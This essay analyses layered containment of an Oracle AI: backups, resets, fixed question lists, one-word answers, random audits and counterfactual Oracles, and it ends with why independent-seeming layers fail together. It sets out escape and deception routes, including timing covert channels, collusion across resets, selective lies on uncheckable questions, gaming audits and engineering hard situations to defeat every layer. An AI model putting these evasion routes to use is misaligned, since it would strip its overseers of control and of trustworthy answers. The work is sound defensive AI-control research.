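GitLab (2017) wrote in an account published the next day that none of its five backup and replication techniques was "working reliably or set up in the first place".

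GitLab was able to restore the database because an engineer happened to have taken an extra snapshot by hand about six hours before the accident, for an unrelated experiment. The restoration took around 18 hours because the test system used slow, cheap disks. GitLab permanently lost the changes users had made between the snapshot and the accident, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. The code itself survived because GitLab stored it separately.

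Nobody had noticed that the daily backup was failing because the only alarm was an email sent after each error, and the receiving mail server rejected these emails for lacking a required form of authentication. Regular tests would have revealed the problem, but GitLab found that nobody was responsible for testing. The company has since automated some of this testing. Its current recovery policy describes a process that restores a randomly chosen snapshot of stored code to a new disk and checks that recent changes are there.

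GitLab had no adversary, and its failures were ordinary oversights, but they were not independent. The repair that emptied the second server also led to the deletion on the first, and GitLab had left disk snapshots off because it trusted its other backup methods. That makes the outage a mild case of common-cause failure. It is also some evidence for layers, since a copy that nobody had intended as a backup saved most of the data.

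Staff at the sealed laboratory would find it harder to notice a failed backup, because a computer with no network link can't email them an alert. Somebody has to check in person, and they should restore a copy to a spare machine instead of just checking that the file exists.

### Harm outside the stored state

Some harm would remain even if every backup worked. Fisher, Craft and colleagues (2024) explain in *Data Confidentiality*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, that an organization can return altered data to an earlier state. But once an unauthorized person has a digital file, the organization has no guaranteed way to get all the copies back. It can only limit the consequences and try to prevent the next leak.

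If an AI has copied itself to a computer elsewhere, restoring the laboratory's machine leaves the other copy running. The restoration might even make matters worse if the staff take it as a sign that the incident is over.

Decisions are probably the more common problem for an Oracle AI, since people consult it to act on its answers. Suppose the AI recommends a design for a dam, and engineers build it. If the staff later discover that the AI was unreliable, they can restore an earlier version and delete the answer, but this does not remove the dam. Some decisions are easy to reverse. For example, a company that has only ordered the concrete can cancel the order. But how much of the harm people can reverse depends on what they did with the answer and how long ago they did it, and restoring a backup does not change either.

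Restoring a backup can also destroy evidence. If the staff load last week's state over the current one, they erase whatever the AI had in memory when it misbehaved. They should first save the current state to a separate disk so they can study it.

### The same AI comes back

Restoring an AI from a backup can fix a passing fault, but if the AI's own disposition caused the problem, the restored AI will have that disposition too. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* notes that an AI's owners could save it at the peak of its energy or motivation and reload that state whenever it began to weaken. Reloading would also bring back any unwelcome traits the AI had when it was saved.

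If the container makes runs reproducible, as Babcock and colleagues recommend, rerunning the restored AI on the same question will repeat the misconduct, so the staff have to change something first. They could drop the question, close the route that the AI used or retrain the AI, but each of these requires some understanding of the cause. If the staff know that an answer was harmful but not why the AI gave it, they may remove one question and leave 999 others that could lead to similar conduct.

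An AI that is unlikely to escape on any one attempt may still be likely to escape over many. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of getting out on each question, independently of the others. Over 1,000 questions, the chance that it gets out at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The staff can restore the machine after each failed attempt, but they can't rely on doing so after a successful one.

### A reset after every answer

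Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom describe resetting the Oracle to a stored state after every answer, whether or not anything has gone wrong, an idea they credit to the philosopher Toby Ord. The AI that answers question 700 then has no memory of the previous 699.

Resets are meant to prevent plans that run across several answers. Without them, the AI could give a harmless-looking answer to question 40 because it would be useful at question 700, or learn from the staff's reactions which arguments work on them. A reset stops the AI from building on its earlier attempts, which the staff can still remember and learn from. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* ranks resets as more useful than nested virtual machines or limits on what the AI is told, though it says only that they prevent "certain types" of long-term plan.

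A reset works only if it removes everything that could carry information to the next run. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an AI agent that its developers reset every hour because it became less active and fell into idle loops after a few hours. Five minutes before each reset, the agent received an automatic message to update its memory files, which it could read again afterwards. The developers wanted the agent to remember, but a laboratory would give its AI the same ability by accident if it forgot to clear one writable disk or if staff pasted earlier answers into later questions.

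Whether the reset works also depends on what the AI wants. It erases the AI's memory, and may remove its reason to plan ahead if it cares only about the current answer. It does not help against an AI that values successors like itself, because such an AI can regard the next run's success as its own. *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses the term "beyond-episode goals" for the more general case, in which a model cares about the consequences of its actions after the current episode ends. An episode here is the period over which training gives the model an incentive to do well. *Scheming AIs* warns that an episode may be longer than it appears, and cites earlier work in which even very simple agents learned to optimize across episodes, though their training method seemed to reward only the present.

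Successive runs might cooperate without shared memory because they start from the same state, so each can work out what the others are likely to do. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives an example with two Oracles. The operators believe any message of up to five bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the reply needs ten bits. They ask each Oracle for half. If they can't check the first half until they have the second, both Oracles' rewards depend on what happens after the operators read the whole message. Each Oracle can then supply half of a dangerous message that leads to the Oracles' release.

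Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to check the first Oracle's answer, reward that Oracle and shut it down before starting the second. The same rule would suit an Oracle with resets, although it limits what the staff can ask. They can check half of a long calculation straight away, but to check half of a ten-year forecast they would have to wait for the result before asking anything else.

A reset can be effective against an AI with shorter-term aims. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that gives advice and receives a reward for the user's approval. In each round the AI can give its most helpful answer, or a slightly worse one that makes the user more reliant on it. In one example, the worse answer costs 0.1 of approval immediately. It then adds 0.01 in every later round, because a reliant user questions the advice less. The AI values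 each round 5% less than the one before. If it gives the worse answer in the first round of a 15-round session, its total later gain is

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097,

which is less than the cost. A sixteenth round raises the gain to about 0.102, so building reliance now pays. Ord's reset corresponds to a session of one round, in which the AI could never recover the cost.

The model assumes that each reset also returns the user's reliance on the AI to zero. However, resetting the AI does not erase the laboratory staff's memory that its last 200 answers were good. Oberman therefore finds that a reset does little to limit the AI's influence over someone who already trusts it when the session begins, and does not undo the effects of advice people have already followed.

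## Pre-chosen questions and restricted answers

The laboratory's fourth layer limits what the staff may ask and, in stricter versions, what the AI may reply. Unlike a backup or a reset, it takes effect before the AI answers.

### Choosing the questions before the AI exists

The laboratory in the example finalizes its 1,000 questions before it switches the AI on. A stricter laboratory would publish them before anyone designs the AI. The AI could not then influence the choice, and outsiders would have time to object to dangerous questions. It would also be hard for the staff to secretly add a question later, because anyone could compare what they asked with the published list.

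The best questions for such a list are narrow, checkable and reversible. "How should the country reform its hospitals?" is too broad, because the AI would have to decide what matters. A question is checkable if people can test the answer, even if they could not have found it themselves. *The NP genie*, a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, collects questions of this kind, such as where to find the remains of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 or intact dinosaur DNA. A question is reversible if people can undo what they did because of a wrong answer. For example, they can recall a ship sent to the wrong patch of ocean, although they lose the money spent on the search.

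The staff could also restrict the AI to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", as Armstrong suggested. This can conflict with the preference for checkable questions. The same blog post includes a request for a sketch of a solution to P versus NP, the problem of whether every puzzle with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Mathematicians could check a full proof but not a bare "no".

Some long answers can be split into short ones. The staff could divide the search area for a missing aircraft into a million numbered squares, then ask 20 yes-or-no questions, one for each binary digit of the right square's number. They could choose all 20 questions in advance and send a ship to check the result. The same method can extract a computer program from the AI, starting with "Is the first bit 1?" The AI might talk staff who were free to improvise into asking such a series. Reviewers could strike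 the series from a published list if they recognized what it was.

### What a conversation adds

A fixed list of questions mainly protects the staff against a long conversation with the AI. Yudkowsky's five role-plays are the best-known attempt to find out how dangerous such a conversation would be. In the first two, in March and July 2002, he played the AI, and each gatekeeper was someone who did not believe any argument could make them release it. They typed in a private chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could refuse for any reason, but had to keep talking. Yudkowsky could not offer real money or favours, and the release had to be voluntary, so tricking someone into typing "You are out" did not count. He staked $10 on the first game and $20 on the second, and won both.

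The other three games were for larger sums. Yudkowsky won the first of these, lost the next two and then stopped.

Without the text of the games, outsiders can't tell how seriously the gatekeepers took their part. The gatekeeper who yielded in the later series has since said they didn't care about the money and were curious about the method, and thought Yudkowsky would lose to anyone with a real reason to win. Yudkowsky's two defeats fit this explanation but are too few to establish it. It's also unclear whether higher stakes would make the game more realistic. A player with thousands of dollars at risk has a reason to refuse even a convincing argument, but a real guard who became convinced that release was right would not.

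Tuxedage, another player, won a game as the AI, then accepted two more to find out whether he had won by skill or luck. He lost both, one of them after two and a half hours and about 13,000 words.

The role-plays all involved hours of free conversation, which a fixed list rules out. If anything, they are a reason to adopt the list.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The advantage seems to have come from how much information the AI could produce quickly. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. A one-word answer is a far tighter restriction, so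 it should remove most of this advantage.

The staff can't assume that false claims would be harder to argue for than true ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained (2026)* describes experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy.

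In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used quiz questions with two possible answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, got people to choose the wrong answer in 46% of its attempts, compared with 35% for humans who were paid to mislead. Its influence faded over repeated questions as people discovered it was unreliable, but it was trying to mislead them on about half. An Oracle that lied once in 1,000 answers would give its users much less reason to become wary.

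How far these results apply outside experiments is disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI is extremely persuasive in studies but finds no evidence that this has carried over to the real world. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from the experiments to elections, but it is less reassuring for the laboratory, whose staff, like the participants, would have sat down to read what the AI writes.

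Restricting the AI to one-word answers prevents it from giving arguments that could mislead the staff, but those arguments could also help them find a mistake. Suppose an engineer asks whether to close a bridge. If the AI can explain that a certain bolt has cracked, the engineer can check that bolt. If it can only answer "yes", the engineer has to inspect the whole bridge or trust the answer.

### Two hundred bytes

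The staff can calculate how much the AI could communicate through its answers. A choice among *n* possibilities carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so each answer carries at most

log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits.

A thousand answers carry at most 1,585 bits, or about 198 bytes. That is enough for about 35 words of ordinary text, or a few times as many with good compression.

This limit holds however intelligent the AI is, and it doesn't depend on a list of possible attacks. It rules out some serious threats entirely. The AI can't copy itself out through its answers, for example, because a one-gigabyte file would take about five billion of them. Armstrong worried that an Oracle might supply brilliant technology with "undetectable 'poison pills'" inside, but 198 bytes are too few to hold a detailed design for a machine.

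However, the calculation counts only the three permitted answers. If the AI can also crash, the staff will see a fourth outcome, and the limit rises to 2 bits per question. If an answer can arrive at any second within an hour, its timing can carry up to 11.8 extra bits, over seven times as many as the answer itself. The staff would need to release answers at fixed times to mask this covert channel.

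More detailed answers raise the limit too. If the staff let the AI give a probability to three decimal places, it has 1,001 possible answers, so each can carry almost 10 bits. Armstrong notes that this increases the risk but may also reduce the number of follow-up questions. The two effects roughly cancel out if the staff would otherwise have needed ten yes-or-no questions to get the same probability.

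A more basic difficulty is that bits measure how many different messages the AI can send, not how much any of them matters. If the question is "Is this vaccine safe enough to give to everyone?", a single wrong bit could do enormous harm. The AI doesn't need to describe the vaccine, because the staff have already described it in the question. Similarly, ten yes-or-no answers can select one of 1,024 reactor designs that the staff have drawn up, even though each design may fill a bookshelf.

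The limit also applies only to the AI's output. If the 1,000 questions average 20 words, they contain roughly 120,000 characters, about 600 times the size of all the answers combined. The AI would learn from them what the staff care about, what they don't know and perhaps what they are planning. Armstrong thought that limiting this input would be less useful than limiting the output, because an Oracle could deduce so much from any question. He argued that people can't measure how much they are giving away, since a superintelligence would be better than they are at finding patterns in the text. Publishing the list early would let more people look for revealing questions, but they couldn't measure how much the questions give away either.

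### Truthful answers that steer events

An AI that never gives a false answer could still sometimes choose what happens. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks an Oracle AI how likely her start-up is to succeed, when her investors will also read the answer. If the Oracle announces a probability of 0.9, they invest, everyone works hard, and the chance of success is 0.9. If it announces 0.1, the investors stay away and the chance is 0.1. Both answers are accurate, so requiring accuracy does not determine which one the Oracle gives.

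Limiting the Oracle to three answers does not solve this. The question "Will the company survive?" might have two answers that would each come true once investors heard it, so an audit would find nothing wrong with either.

People can make predictions come true even without investors. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider (2026)* describes an experiment in which 201 participants repeated a choice task for five rounds and learned after each round what an AI had predicted they would do. The AI's method of prediction never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants adapted to the predictions.

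Heitzig doesn't want to prevent answers from influencing people, since people consult an Oracle in order to act on what they learn. He wants to stop the Oracle from choosing among self-fulfilling answers. His Oracle reports a set *C* of probabilities instead of a single one. Let *f*(*C*′) be the probability of the event if the Oracle announces *C*′. The Oracle has to report the smallest set for which

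*C* = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C* }.

The set contains exactly the probabilities that could result if people took some part of the set as their answer and acted on it. That part can be empty, which means the Oracle declines to answer. Heitzig proves that a smallest set of this kind always exists, so the Oracle has no choice of answer under the rule.

For simple questions, he restricts the answer to an interval. Under a mild assumption, the interval runs from the probability without an announcement to the self-fulfilling value that people would reach by asking repeatedly. If the start-up would have a 0.3 chance of success with no announcement, and each announcement of a low chance discouraged investors further until the chance settled at 0.1, the Oracle would report "0.1 to 0.3".

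The laboratory could adopt a cruder version, in which the AI must answer "undetermined" whenever "yes" and "no" would both come true. Either version works only if the AI honestly estimates how people would react to each possible answer, and the staff can observe the reaction only to the answer it gives. An answer of "undetermined" would also be hard to prove wrong, because the staff would have to show that the AI knew otherwise. An AI that wanted to withhold something could therefore use this answer fairly safely.

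### Auditing a random sample

The staff might decide to trust the AI if its answers keep being right. Armstrong proposed asking only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, and thoroughly checking a random selection of the answers. The staff should make the selection after the AI has answered. If they use special test questions instead, an AI that recognizes them can behave well on those and differently on the rest. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour.

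Suppose the laboratory keeps the AI running long after the first 1,000 questions, until it has given a million answers. The staff pick 1,000 of these at random, check them and find no errors. If the AI's true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is about (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

The staff can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%. This is a good result for an AI that makes honest mistakes, but even after this clean audit, a million answers could still include about 3,000 wrong ones.

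If only one answer in the million is harmful, the chance that it is among the 1,000 checked is

1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1%.

If one of 1,000,000 answers were harmful, the staff would have to check 950,000 to have a 95% chance of catching it. The original list of 1,000 questions would require less checking, but checking 100 answers would still give only a 10% chance of catching a single harmful one.

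An error rate counts all errors equally, which is reasonable when they occur more or less at random. But a deceptive AI can choose which questions to answer falsely. It could answer honestly 999,999 times and lie only about the vaccine, and its record would make people more likely to believe the lie. It could also lie only on questions that nobody can check. Armstrong's condition that people could solve every question is therefore very important, but it also excludes many of the questions for which people would want a superhuman AI.

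The audit might still deter an AI that fears being caught. But if the staff check one answer in 1,000, lying is worthwhile unless the AI considers being caught at least 999 times as bad as a successful lie is good.

A better policy is to check every answer that an irreversible action depends on, and sample the rest. The staff would have to do this before anyone acts, since finding the lie about the vaccine a year later would be too late to help much. They would also have to recognize which answers are important. This is easy for the vaccine, but an answer about the strength of an alloy may become important only when somebody builds an aircraft from it.

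### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke probably have the strongest reply to the worry about manipulation. They assume that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape, and that at least one of its possible outputs would eventually get it released. They then describe two Oracles that would be safe under these assumptions and would still have a reason to give useful answers.

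The counterfactual Oracle receives a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After it answers, a random process occasionally triggers an "erasure", and the staff never see the answer. An automatic system later compares the answer with what happened in the world and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the system shuts the Oracle down with no reward before the staff read the answer.

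Let *F* be the quantity the staff want to know, such as a company's profit next year, and *o* the Oracle's answer. Let *I* equal 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. One suitable reward is

*R* = −*I*(*F* − *o*)².

The expected reward, given an erasure, is

−Var(*F*) − (*o* − *m*)²,

where *m* is the average value of *F* in cases of erasure. The Oracle can't affect the first term, because nobody has seen its answer. It does best by making the second term zero, which it achieves by answering *o* = *m*. A manipulative answer gains it nothing, since people read the answer only in cases where its reward is already fixed at zero. (Real rewards would need a constant added so that accurate answers score above zero, but this doesn't change which answer is best.)

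This argument removes the motive to manipulate people, so the Oracle doesn't have to be limited to a few bits. The design does depend on several assumptions:

- The Oracle cares only about its reward for the current question, and not, for example, about the success of later runs.
- The Oracle can't manipulate the automatic checker. Even an erased answer goes to a piece of software, and a flaw in that software could be a way out. A single number gives the Oracle less to work with than free text.
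- The staff never read an erased answer, and they don't put the same question to a second Oracle. If they did, the first Oracle would be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.
- The staff can specify the question precisely enough for the checker to score it. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, they have to be ready to test the treatment whenever there is an erasure.

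Learning is also slow. If 1% of answers are erased, the Oracle gets only about ten useful lessons from 1,000 questions.

The answers can be wrong in an interesting way too. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, a company made its normal profit. When the prediction was public, the company made 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of whatever the Oracle had predicted. For a company with a normal profit of 6, the Oracle learned to predict 6, and publishing this raised the actual profit to

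0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

The Oracle's error fell to zero for erased predictions but not for public ones. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true for this company, but the Oracle had no reason to give it.

Heitzig objects that such an Oracle describes the wrong world, because its answer rests on the assumption that nobody will read it, and anyone who reads it knows that this is false. This is a problem for the founder who wants to know how her company will do, but much less of one for warnings. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems (2021)* points out, people who ask about future risks want predictions that stop being true once they hear them. If the Oracle predicts that unprotected houses will flood and the town then builds a wall, the prediction has served its purpose. The same paper describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the AI's internal planning model, so the staff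 don't have to throw away real answers.

A counterfactual Oracle can do more than forecast. In 2019 a contest offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to ask an Oracle. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for this design asked what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. For instance, the staff could ask what a team of chemists would conclude after a year's study. In most cases the staff would read the prediction, and the chemists would not need to do the study. After an erasure, the chemists would have to do it so that the checker could compare their conclusion with the answer.

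A newer proposal from Bengio and colleagues is meant to remove the motive more thoroughly, using a predictor that would have no stake in the effects of any answer, read or unread. But their safety argument does not cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or harm from people who misuse accurate answers. The staff would therefore still have to check important answers, even if the AI had no motive to deceive them.

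### Choosing from a safe list

The other design by Armstrong and O'Rourke, the low-bandwidth Oracle, removes the opportunity to manipulate people rather than the motive. The Oracle must choose its answer from a list that contains nothing that could get it released. The designers might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. The laboratory's "yes", "no" and "undetermined" are a very short list of this kind.

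People always read this Oracle's answer, and its reward depends on what happens next. Suppose the staff list 11 companies and ask which one's shares will do best over the coming week. The Oracle could receive a reward of 1 if its choice comes first, 0.9 if it comes second, and so on down to 0 for last place. This gives it an incentive to name the company whose shares will do best *after the company is named*. If investors follow its advice, this may be a company that would otherwise have done badly. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the Oracle replies. They consider the worst questions to be those where the Oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

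The design can handle some questions that have no obvious right answer. To find out which research project deserves money, the staff could fund the Oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the Oracle according to how much better its choice did. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow the staff's judgement of "better" to be entirely subjective. This makes the Oracle more useful but also gives it a reason to choose projects that will impress the staff. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns of a similar effect when people train an Oracle through feedback, since the Oracle learns which responses earn their approval.

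Like the counterfactual design, this one assumes that the Oracle maximizes only its next reward. If the Oracle planned further ahead, the designers would have to approve whole series of answers instead of single ones. There are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to answer the laboratory's 1,000 questions, a number with 478 digits.

The designers must also be right that every answer on the list is safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that a single "yes" or "no" would lead to an Oracle's release, and this seems right for most questions. But a "yes" to "Is it safe to connect this AI to the internet?" could lead to its release, and a false "yes" to the vaccine question could kill people even if the AI stayed confined. The designers therefore have to consider what people would do after each possible answer to each question, which means 3,000 cases for the laboratory.

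## Why sound layers can fail together

None of the laboratory's four layers is perfect, but none needs to be if all four rarely fail at once. This is the main hope behind stacking precautions, and it depends on whether the layers tend to fail in the same situations.

### Multiplying small numbers

Suppose that each of two layers lets through one escape attempt in 1,000. If the layers fail independently, so that a failure of one makes a failure of the other neither more nor less likely, the chance that both let an attempt through is

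0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Four such layers would let through one attempt in a trillion. This makes layering look like a bargain, since nobody knows how to build a single layer that good, while four mediocre ones seem quite achievable.

The multiplication is valid only if each layer could stop the attempt by itself. The laboratory's backup can't recall a file that has already left, so the staff have at most three layers against a leak. The layers must also fail independently, which is much harder to check.

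The staff can't practically confirm a very low failure rate by testing all four layers together and counting the failures. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, it takes about 4,600 trials without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 trials. The number of trials rises in proportion as the claimed failure rate falls, so a rate of one in a trillion would take about 4.6 trillion. Butler and Finelli found the same problem with life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence at very low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. A designer who quotes one in a trillion has therefore assumed independence, or something like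 it.

### Swiss cheese and Fukushima Daiichi

The psychologist James Reason compared layered defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier, and each hole is a weakness in it, such as a faulty alarm or a badly trained operator. An accident happens only when holes in all the slices line up and a hazard passes through. The model is popular in aviation and medicine. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) notes that the interim report from the Seoul summit on AI safety highlights it too.

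If the layers' weaknesses are unrelated, a few layers will stop nearly every threat. In a common-cause failure, one event or mistake opens the same gap in every layer, so a single threat can get through them all.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from the electricity grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and emergency diesel generators started powering the cooling that the fuel still needed. The layers had worked up to this point, but less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the site and left only one of the plant's 13 generators able to supply power, and the fuel in three reactors melted.

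If each generator had failed independently with a probability of 1%, the chance of losing 12 or more would have been far below one in a billion billion. But most of the generators and much of the equipment that distributed their power were in basements. A few generators of a different, air-cooled design stood at ground level. The water spared some of them but ruined their electrical panels, which were in the basement. A fourteenth generator might have changed the outcome if it had been on a hill with its own panels and cables, but it would have added almost no protection in another basement.

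The plant's owner had identified this threat in 2008, when it calculated that a tsunami of over 15 metres was possible. The accident is good evidence that one event can defeat many working backups, but weaker evidence that designers can't foresee such events.

The laboratory could have a similar weakness if one administrator sets up the emulator, the network and the backups and misunderstands how they connect. Services that several layers relied on also contributed to the 2026 escape at OpenAI. Designers can look for causes like these by asking how many layers would fail if any one person, cable, password or program did.

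### Hard situations

Layers can also fail together even when they share no parts and no single event damages them. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this while studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Engineers hoped that teams who never spoke to each other would make unrelated mistakes.

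Eckhardt and Lee explain the difficulty with two coins. Under one condition, each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another condition 60%. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time overall, so multiplication predicts two tails in 25% of tosses. The true figure is

0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26.

The coins don't affect each other at all. They land tails together a little too often because they are always under the same condition.

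The same reasoning works for layers. Let *x* be a situation that the layers might face, and let θ(*x*) be the chance that a layer fails in it. Suppose two similar layers fail independently once we know the situation, so that both fail in situation *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the situations that arise, which we write as E, gives E[θ²]. The variance of θ, a measure of how much it differs from one situation to another, equals E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Therefore

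P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Multiplication gives only (E[θ])², which omits the variance of θ. That variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same in practically every situation. So multiplication gives too low an answer whenever some situations are harder than others, as is nearly always the case.

Littlewood and his co-authors reason that if one layer has failed, the situation is probably a hard one, so the other layer is more likely to fail too. Keeping the design teams apart doesn't help, because their derivation already assumes that the teams had no influence on each other.

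In Eckhardt and Lee's model, θ(*x*) is the proportion of programs that would fail on input *x*, out of all the programs that competent teams might have written. For the laboratory, θ(*x*) would be the proportion of competent designers whose layer would fail in situation *x*. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the same idea to hardware whose chance of failing varies with its environment. The Fukushima flood was an extreme case, with θ close to 1 for anything in a basement.

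### The four layers in numbers

Suppose that 99% of the situations the laboratory faces are ordinary, and that each layer fails in one in 1,000 of these. The other 1% are hard, and each layer fails in half of them. Each layer's overall failure rate is then

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599,

or about 0.6%. Independence would give 0.00599⁴, about 1.3 in a billion, for all four layers. The true figure is

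0.99 × 0.001⁴ + 0.01 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.000625,

or about 6 in 10,000. The staff would have underestimated the risk by a factor of nearly 500,000.

| Number of layers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Actual chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 167 | 1 in 167 |
| 2 | 1 in 28,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 3 | 1 in 4.7 million | 1 in 800 |
| 4 | 1 in 780 million | 1 in 1,600 |

The second layer is useful, but each later layer only halves the risk. The laboratory would need 23 layers of this kind to reach the figure that multiplication gave for four.

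Almost all the remaining risk comes from the hard situations. Eliminating every failure in ordinary situations would hardly change the chance that all four layers fail, but cutting each layer's failure rate in hard situations from a half to a quarter would reduce that chance by a factor of 16.

The staff could discover this kind of dependence by giving all four layers the same tests. In 1,000 random tests, any given pair of layers would fail together two or three times, whereas independent layers would fail together about once in 28,000 tests. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly think it feasible to detect signs that layers are not independent, although nobody can confirm independence to the level that a very low failure rate would require. The shared tests can reveal dependence only if they include the hard situations.

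So far the situations have arisen at random, which is reasonable for accidents. An AI that wanted to leave would look for a hard situation and try to bring it about. If it could do so, the rarity of hard situations would no longer protect the staff, and the chance that all four layers fail would be

0.5⁴ = 6.25%.

This is 100 times the rate for random situations. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) similarly point out in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that attackers control the mix of attacks on computer networks. A defence's average performance is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against an attacker who has studied it.

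Even 6% could understate the risk from an AI that can try more than once. If finished layers always respond in the same way, repeating a failed attempt in the same situation achieves nothing, but a different hard situation might get past all four layers. If there were 100 hard situations, each with a separate 6.25% chance of doing so, at least one almost certainly would. The real chance would probably be lower because hard situations tend to resemble one another, so a layer that withstands one is likely to withstand others. The AI would also have to find a situation that works without setting off an alarm. But an AI that could study copies of the layers, or reason accurately about their designs, might not need many attempts.

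All these figures are invented, and the hard situations are deliberately very hard. Eckhardt and Lee also had to invent numbers, since nobody had measured how θ varies, but theirs are milder. In their main illustration, about 99% of inputs cause no failures in any program, and even the worst inputs cause only a tenth of programs to fail. A majority vote among five programs then fails about 100 times less often than a single program, but it would fail more than 100,000 times less often if the programs failed independently. Reaching a failure rate of one in a billion would take 17 programs instead of five.

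On a question that most programs get wrong, adding more programs to a vote makes a wrong majority more likely. This affects the proposal by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom to put one question to several Oracles. Suppose each of three Oracles independently has a 60% chance of answering a hard yes-or-no question wrongly. The majority will be wrong about 65% of the time, so asking all three is worse than asking one. If the staff act only on unanimous answers, all three Oracles will agree on the wrong answer about 22% of the time, which is better but still much too often for a question about a vaccine.

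### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of independence in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to determine from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They gave all the students the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped clear of ambiguities, and told them not to discuss the project with each other.

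Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before the experiment began. The tests were different for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a twenty-eighth program, an earlier version of which had been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence.

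The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the middle point might not be the one they had expected. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed in all 37 of those cases. Programs from both universities shared faults, so a common teacher can't be the whole explanation. In a questionnaire, the students had named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

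Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing this result and did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. They had tested one small problem, and most of the students had less than a year's programming experience outside their degrees, although the most experienced real-time programmer among them also made several of the shared mistakes. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report that, on average, a majority vote among three of the 27 programs was about ten times as reliable as a single program. But some trios were considerably worse than some single programs, so a designer who builds only one trio can't rely on the average.

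N-version programming has become more attractive now that language models can write programs cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with creating many versions from one specification. A laboratory could now have ten emulators instead of one. But ten emulators written by the same model might share more mistakes than ten programs written by different students.

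### Secure parts that leak when connected

In the examples so far, every layer that let something through had its own weakness. But a system sometimes leaks even when each part is secure.

A system has a strict security property called noninterference if nothing its secret users do can change what its public users see. The isolation proof for the seL4 microkernel establishes a property in this family. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that systems with such a property can lose it when connected.

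A small device shows how a connection can create a leak. It takes in two secret bits, *a* and *b*, and generates a random bit, *r*. It sends *r* out on a secret line and publishes

*a* ⊕ *b* ⊕ *r*,

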